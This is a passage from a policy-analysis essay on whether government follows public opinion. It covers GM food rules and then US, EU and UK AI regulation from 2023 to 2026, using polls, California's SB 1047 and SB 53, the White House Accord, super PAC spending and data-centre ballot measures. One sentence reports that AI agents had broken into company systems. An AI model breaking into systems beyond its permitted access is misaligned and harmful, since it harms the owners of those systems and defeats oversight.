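GM food may also be an unusual case. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000 and compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated them between 1970 and 2004. They found little difference on average and only a modest shift towards stricter European rules. People hear about cases when the two sides disagree, so famous disputes are a poor basis for a general theory. A random sample avoids that problem, though like Burstein's sample of bills it gives minor cases the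 same weight as major ones.

Smart and colleagues cite another explanation from Graff and colleagues (2009), who argue that the interests opposed to GM crops were stronger in Europe than elsewhere. European chemical firms were behind their American rivals in the technology and had less to gain from approvals.

Vogel's account also gives too little weight to the different starting points. The American framework (1986) and the European approval law (1990) both predate the mad cow crisis. Status quo bias favored GM food in the United States, where opponents had to pass a law to stop it, and hindered it in Europe, where a crop needed permission. The EU approved several GM products under the 1990 law before 1998, so the law alone did not cause the halt. Public anger gave governments a reason to use the veto that the law provided.

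If public pressure made Europe's rules strict, they should loosen when the pressure fades. In 2010, 66 percent of Europeans said they were worried about GM ingredients in food. In 2019, only 27 percent picked them from a list of concerns, though choosing from a list produces lower figures than asking about each item separately. The gene-editing law followed seven years later, as Vogel's account would predict. But plant breeders had also lobbied for it, and the EU kept its approval rules for conventional GM crops, which still need a qualified majority or the Commission's consent.

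## Public opinion and AI regulation since 2023

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, and most already wanted it managed carefully before ChatGPT made it widely known. Yet by December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, the president had tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and the main federal policy was a voluntary agreement with AI companies.

### What the polls ask

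In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of registered voters that ended on 5 October 2026, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI (International Business Times, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026). Majorities also thought that the Trump administration (57 percent) and Congress (54 percent) were not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

Other pollsters asked different questions and got similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a progressive polling project that also advises on political messages. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards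 ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) covers one by the Harris polling firm for a Harvard research centre. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, produced *New Polling*.

| Poll and month of publication | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Stricter government regulation | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour |
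| Navigator, October 2026 | More or less regulation | 66% more, 12% less |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The pace of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, October 2026 | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favour |
| Fox News, May 2026 | How urgent federal action is | 40% extremely urgent, 37% very urgent |
| AI Policy Institute, undated | Guardrails or no regulation, in states with close Senate races | 81% guardrails, 6% no regulation |

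The last question offers only "guardrails" or nothing, so anyone who wants even mild rules has to choose guardrails. The 81 percent therefore doesn't show that demand is stronger in those states than nationally, where Navigator found 66 percent. But pollsters with very different politics find opinion leaning the same way, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the advocates' questions.

Navigator Research found majority support for more AI regulation even among frequent users (62 percent) and people who love the technology (57 percent). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened.

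The polls are much less clear about who should regulate AI. In December 2025 a Fox News poll found voters split between the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). Navigator let people pick up to three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, and 33 percent picked a new federal agency, compared with 48 percent for independent experts. But when the Harris poll asked directly about a government agency, 74 percent wanted one. A politician can find support in these numbers for a federal regulator, for state laws or for letting the industry regulate itself.

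### How much AI matters to voters

Demand for regulation has changed little in recent years. Navigator's 66 percent was six points higher than in December 2025. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a campaign group's compilation of polls, cites an April 2025 poll in which 64 percent of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI.

Salience has changed much more. When Navigator Research surveyed voters in December 2025, 7 percent put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October, level with crime and taxes. But 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, 44 percent jobs and the economy, and 41 percent health care.

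If everyone named five issues, the shares would add up to 500 percent, so AI's 21 percent would be only about 4 percent of all the choices. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that a September poll of 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. An organisation that wants more public control of AI commissioned the poll, so the low ranking was probably not the result it wanted.

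In the Fox News poll, 77 percent called federal action extremely or very urgent. That is compatible with this, because people will call many things urgent when a pollster asks about them one at a time.

Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to vote for. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, found little disagreement between Republicans and Democrats about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle it. The Annenberg researchers see an opportunity for whichever party can convince the public that it has the right approach. Until one does, legislators risk little by ignoring the demand for regulation.

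### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

It is hard to say what Californians thought of the bill. A poll for supporters of AI regulation found 70 percent in favour that August. One for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against, after telling respondents that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars. Most respondents were probably hearing about the bill for the first time, so each pollster was largely measuring reactions to its own description. Neutral polls on AI in general suggest that a majority would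 have supported safety rules in principle, but they don't show whether it would have supported this bill.

Organised interests were divided over the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, while prominent AI scientists, the actors' union and Elon Musk supported it. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom said he vetoed it because it targeted the largest models regardless of how they were used and could give the public a false sense of security. Nothing in the record shows that the polls affected his decision. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

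Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It drops the earlier bill's requirement for a shutdown plan and its broad liability for harm, and it limits fines to $1 million per violation.

Support for AI regulation was about as high in 2025 as in 2024, so support alone cannot explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 became law. The two bills differed in content. Newsom appointed a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 followed their advice to concentrate on transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the other large companies opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047. Public opinion may have kept legislators working on the issue, but negotiations among legislators, experts and companies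 determined how strict the law was.

### Washington and the states

Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, Congress almost blocked most state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Few people noticed the clause, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known it was there.

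The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI regulation on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The available polling suggested that the public opposed it too. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the moratorium, found voters against it by about three to one. But senators also faced a great deal of organised pressure. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, along with child-safety campaigners and musicians' groups that wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of singers.

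The margin also exaggerates how many senators disliked the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, had spent the previous days negotiating a shorter version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. When Blackburn withdrew from the deal, the clause no longer had the votes, and Cruz joined the majority to remove it. Senators who would have accepted a compromise had no reason to vote to keep a clause that would be removed anyway. The vote shows that defending the moratorium had become unattractive, which is some evidence that senators anticipated public disapproval. But state officials who wanted to keep their powers could have had the same effect without public pressure.

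After an attempt to put a similar clause in the annual defence bill failed in late 2025, President Trump acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband grants. The order avoided the veto points that had stopped the moratorium, but it could not repeal state laws. Later that month New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 67 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though their general disapproval of Trump may account for part of that.

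### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, promising to follow safety principles and accept independent audits. The commitments carry no consequences for companies that break them, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. In December the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

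The timing fits the idea that officials act when an election is near. Nine days earlier, pollsters had finished a survey in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, the highest share since pollsters first asked the question in March.

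There are other explanations, however. Leaders of the AI companies had called for a slowdown that month so that regulation could catch up, and AI agents had recently broken into company systems. Voters, executives and White House staff were all reacting to the same news. The companies also had their own reasons to prefer a voluntary agreement to a law. No public account of the negotiations shows what part the polls played.

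An accord without penalties also falls short of the stricter government regulation that the polls asked about. In the October Reuters/Ipsos survey, which began the day after the signing, 57 percent still said the administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. Few respondents can have known the accord's details by then, so this is weak evidence that it disappointed them.

Congress had three major AI proposals before it in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Such a regulator is close to the agency that 74 percent of voters favoured in the Harris poll, so on this point these legislators' positions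 match the public's.

So far the three proposals are only positions. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, which gives them control of committees and hearings from January. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has opposed slowing AI down. Only one of the proposals had a Republican backer.

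### Election spending in 2026

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections through two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, favors light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

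Over a quarter of this spending went to one contest, the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the higher spending on his side, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the race is weak evidence of how much influence political spending has.

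The networks were more cautious after that. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. This would fit Culpepper's claim that business loses power when an issue becomes salient. But a lobby has other reasons to spend on safe seats, because it can expect gratitude from the winners and advertise a high success rate.

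Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, the most it spent on any close general-election race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, White (2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups put into competitive races went to losing candidates.

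Several news outlets concluded that voters had punished politicians who supported AI. The main statistic comes from Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats, 13 were boosters. Newsweek's comparison leaves out how many boosters kept their seats, so it can't show whether boosters were more likely to lose. If 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, about 13 of the 15 would be expected to be boosters even if AI had nothing to do with their defeats. Republicans also did badly across the country, losing at least seven Senate seats.

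After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what drove their vote. AI came last, at 1 percent, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters ranked AI companies and data centres with health insurers and drug companies.

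The 1 percent figure probably understates AI's effect. A voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may well answer "cost of living". According to Newsweek, Andrews's advertisements also linked the two issues by presenting Graham as more concerned with promoting a data centre than with reducing living costs. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. The 1 percent figure and Chow's claim could both be true if AI mattered mainly through prices, though nobody has shown how many votes it moved.

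The election may affect policy even if AI decided very few seats. Legislators have to guess why their colleagues lost, and many will have read that data centres were to blame. If they conclude that voters punish support for the industry, they will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

### Data centres

Policy has followed opinion most closely on data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. On election day, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and opponents of development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

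A measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, so these 40 results do not show that 98 percent of American towns oppose data centres. National polls are a better guide to general opposition, though their results vary with the question. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, while a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June put the figure at 57 percent. In the June poll, 77 percent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*.

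The parties differ more over data centres in Congress than they do elsewhere. Newsweek's scorecard gave congressional Republicans an average of 3.64 out of 5 for supporting data centres and Democrats 1.97. Among voters nationally, 69 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans wanted to limit construction in October. But at a Newsweek webinar that Mills describes, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. Party loyalty may matter less when a data centre would be built nearby.

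State politicians have moved too. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, saw the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro, both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo thought they were responding to the public, but he had not seen their private polls. Shapiro won and Abbott lost. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all included a hard line on data centres in their platforms. Public opinion therefore seems to be influencing policy both because some officials adapt and because voters replace others. It is too early to know what the new governors will do in office.

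The public can control data centres more easily than AI models. People can see the building and read the electricity bill, and the officials who decide live nearby. In some places voters can decide the question themselves. Status quo bias also helps opponents of data centres, because these projects usually need permits and a power connection. It hurts supporters of rules for AI models, because companies in the United States can generally release models without permission.

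Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two surveys, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. Yet 57 percent thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 percent felt too poorly informed to do so. Officials' views moved in the same direction as the public's after the release of ChatGPT, probably for the same reason, so the change is better evidence of shared experience than of officials listening to voters.

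A vote against a data centre is an imperfect guide to what people think about AI. Residents would object to a large, noisy warehouse that uses a lot of water whatever the computers inside were doing. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described data centres as "soulless" places where nobody works, and some feared that they would help companies collect personal data. A council that blocks a data centre has responded to its residents, but its decision will not make AI models safer, and the company may build elsewhere.

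### Direct tests of responsiveness on AI

Very few researchers have tested statistically whether policymakers respond to the public on AI. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared 4.9 million public #AI Twitter posts from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress. Schiff also sorted the posts by theme, such as innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition with other countries.

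Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows how far Congress's posts rose above their usual weekly number when public posting was one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) higher.

| Theme of the posts | Increase in posts by Congress | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All posts about AI | 22.4% | Yes |
| Innovation and the economy | 20.2% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13.1% | No |
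| International competition | 3.7% | No |

In the other direction, a similar rise in posts by Congress was associated with only 2.4 percent more public posts. Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general but had no special influence on the ethical questions, where calls for public participation have been strongest.

The gap between 22.4 and 2.4 percent is weaker evidence about who led than it appears, because both figures compare posts within the same week and can't show who posted first. Congress also posted only about seven times a week, compared with about 31,000 posts by the public, so a few extra posts from Congress are a large percentage increase. The statistical evidence for a link was about equally strong in both directions. Schiff's second analysis is more convincing because it tests whether one group's posts predict the other's in later weeks. Public posting accounted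 for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's posts, and Congress had no comparable effect on the public.

The finding about ethics is also uncertain. The estimates for innovation (20.2 percent) and ethics (13.1 percent) are close enough that the difference could be due to chance, even though only one is statistically significant.

People who post with the hashtag #AI are unlikely to resemble the public. Many probably work in technology or marketing, which might explain why they wrote far more about innovation than about ethics. The study also measures attention, so it can show that legislators talked about AI when others did, but not that they adopted anyone's preferred policy. Schiff mentions a broader study by Barberá and colleagues (2019), which covered 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. AI may have been an exception to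 that finding, or the hashtag's users may have been closer to an interest group than to the general public.

An analysis of recorded votes on AI in the European Parliament found no discernible link between how members voted and public opinion as measured by surveys. Members' national parties best predicted their votes. When the analysis compared parties instead of individuals, small parties seemed to respond to public opinion on AI, while large ones did not. Small parties may have to follow their voters more closely to survive. But this pattern appeared only after the main test found no link, so it needs to be confirmed with other votes.

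### Europe and Britain

The European Union has had a general AI law since August 2024, though no public outcry prompted it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people were thinking about the subject. Governments and Parliament were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared, and they added rules for general-purpose models. Companies and several governments later complained that the rules would hold Europe back, and in July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

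In Britain, a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72 percent of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62 percent two years earlier. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. The EU did pass a law, but then delayed part of it. The strength of public demand did not determine the timing in either case.

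### Late or separate

Supporters of AI regulation often argue that policy is only lagging behind public opinion. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, writes that "public support often precedes political action" and that campaigners need time to turn opinions into demands. It compares AI safety with marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance, which all had majority support in polls years before politicians introduced bills on them.

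Those examples are less encouraging than the group intends, because they show that popular policies can go unenacted for decades. About half the states have legalised marijuana, but it remains illegal under federal law. Members of Congress still have no term limits, and the United States still has no universal health insurance.

The better argument that policy lags opinion comes from research on American states, where policy moved towards opinion through small changes over many years. AI policy shows some signs of the same pattern. California passed a law a year after the first veto, New York followed, and the bills now in Congress would do far more than the voluntary accord. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues also tripled in ten months.

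The other view, that policy can differ from public opinion as long as few voters care enough to act on it, fits the federal record better. Large majorities have wanted more regulation throughout, but federal policy has changed mainly when there was also other pressure, such as from state officials defending their powers or companies asking for rules. Where AI causes problems that people can see, as data centres do, they have been able to get their way within months, often without the help of a political party.

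If government response depends on salience, the new Congress should find it easier to act on electricity prices and jobs than on tests for advanced models, even though majorities favour both. If policy merely lags behind opinion, binding safety rules should follow even if AI stays well below the cost of living in voters' priorities. The lag would still matter, because AI models change much faster than most things legislatures regulate, and a law that gives voters in 2030 what they wanted in 2026 may apply to systems that few people still use.
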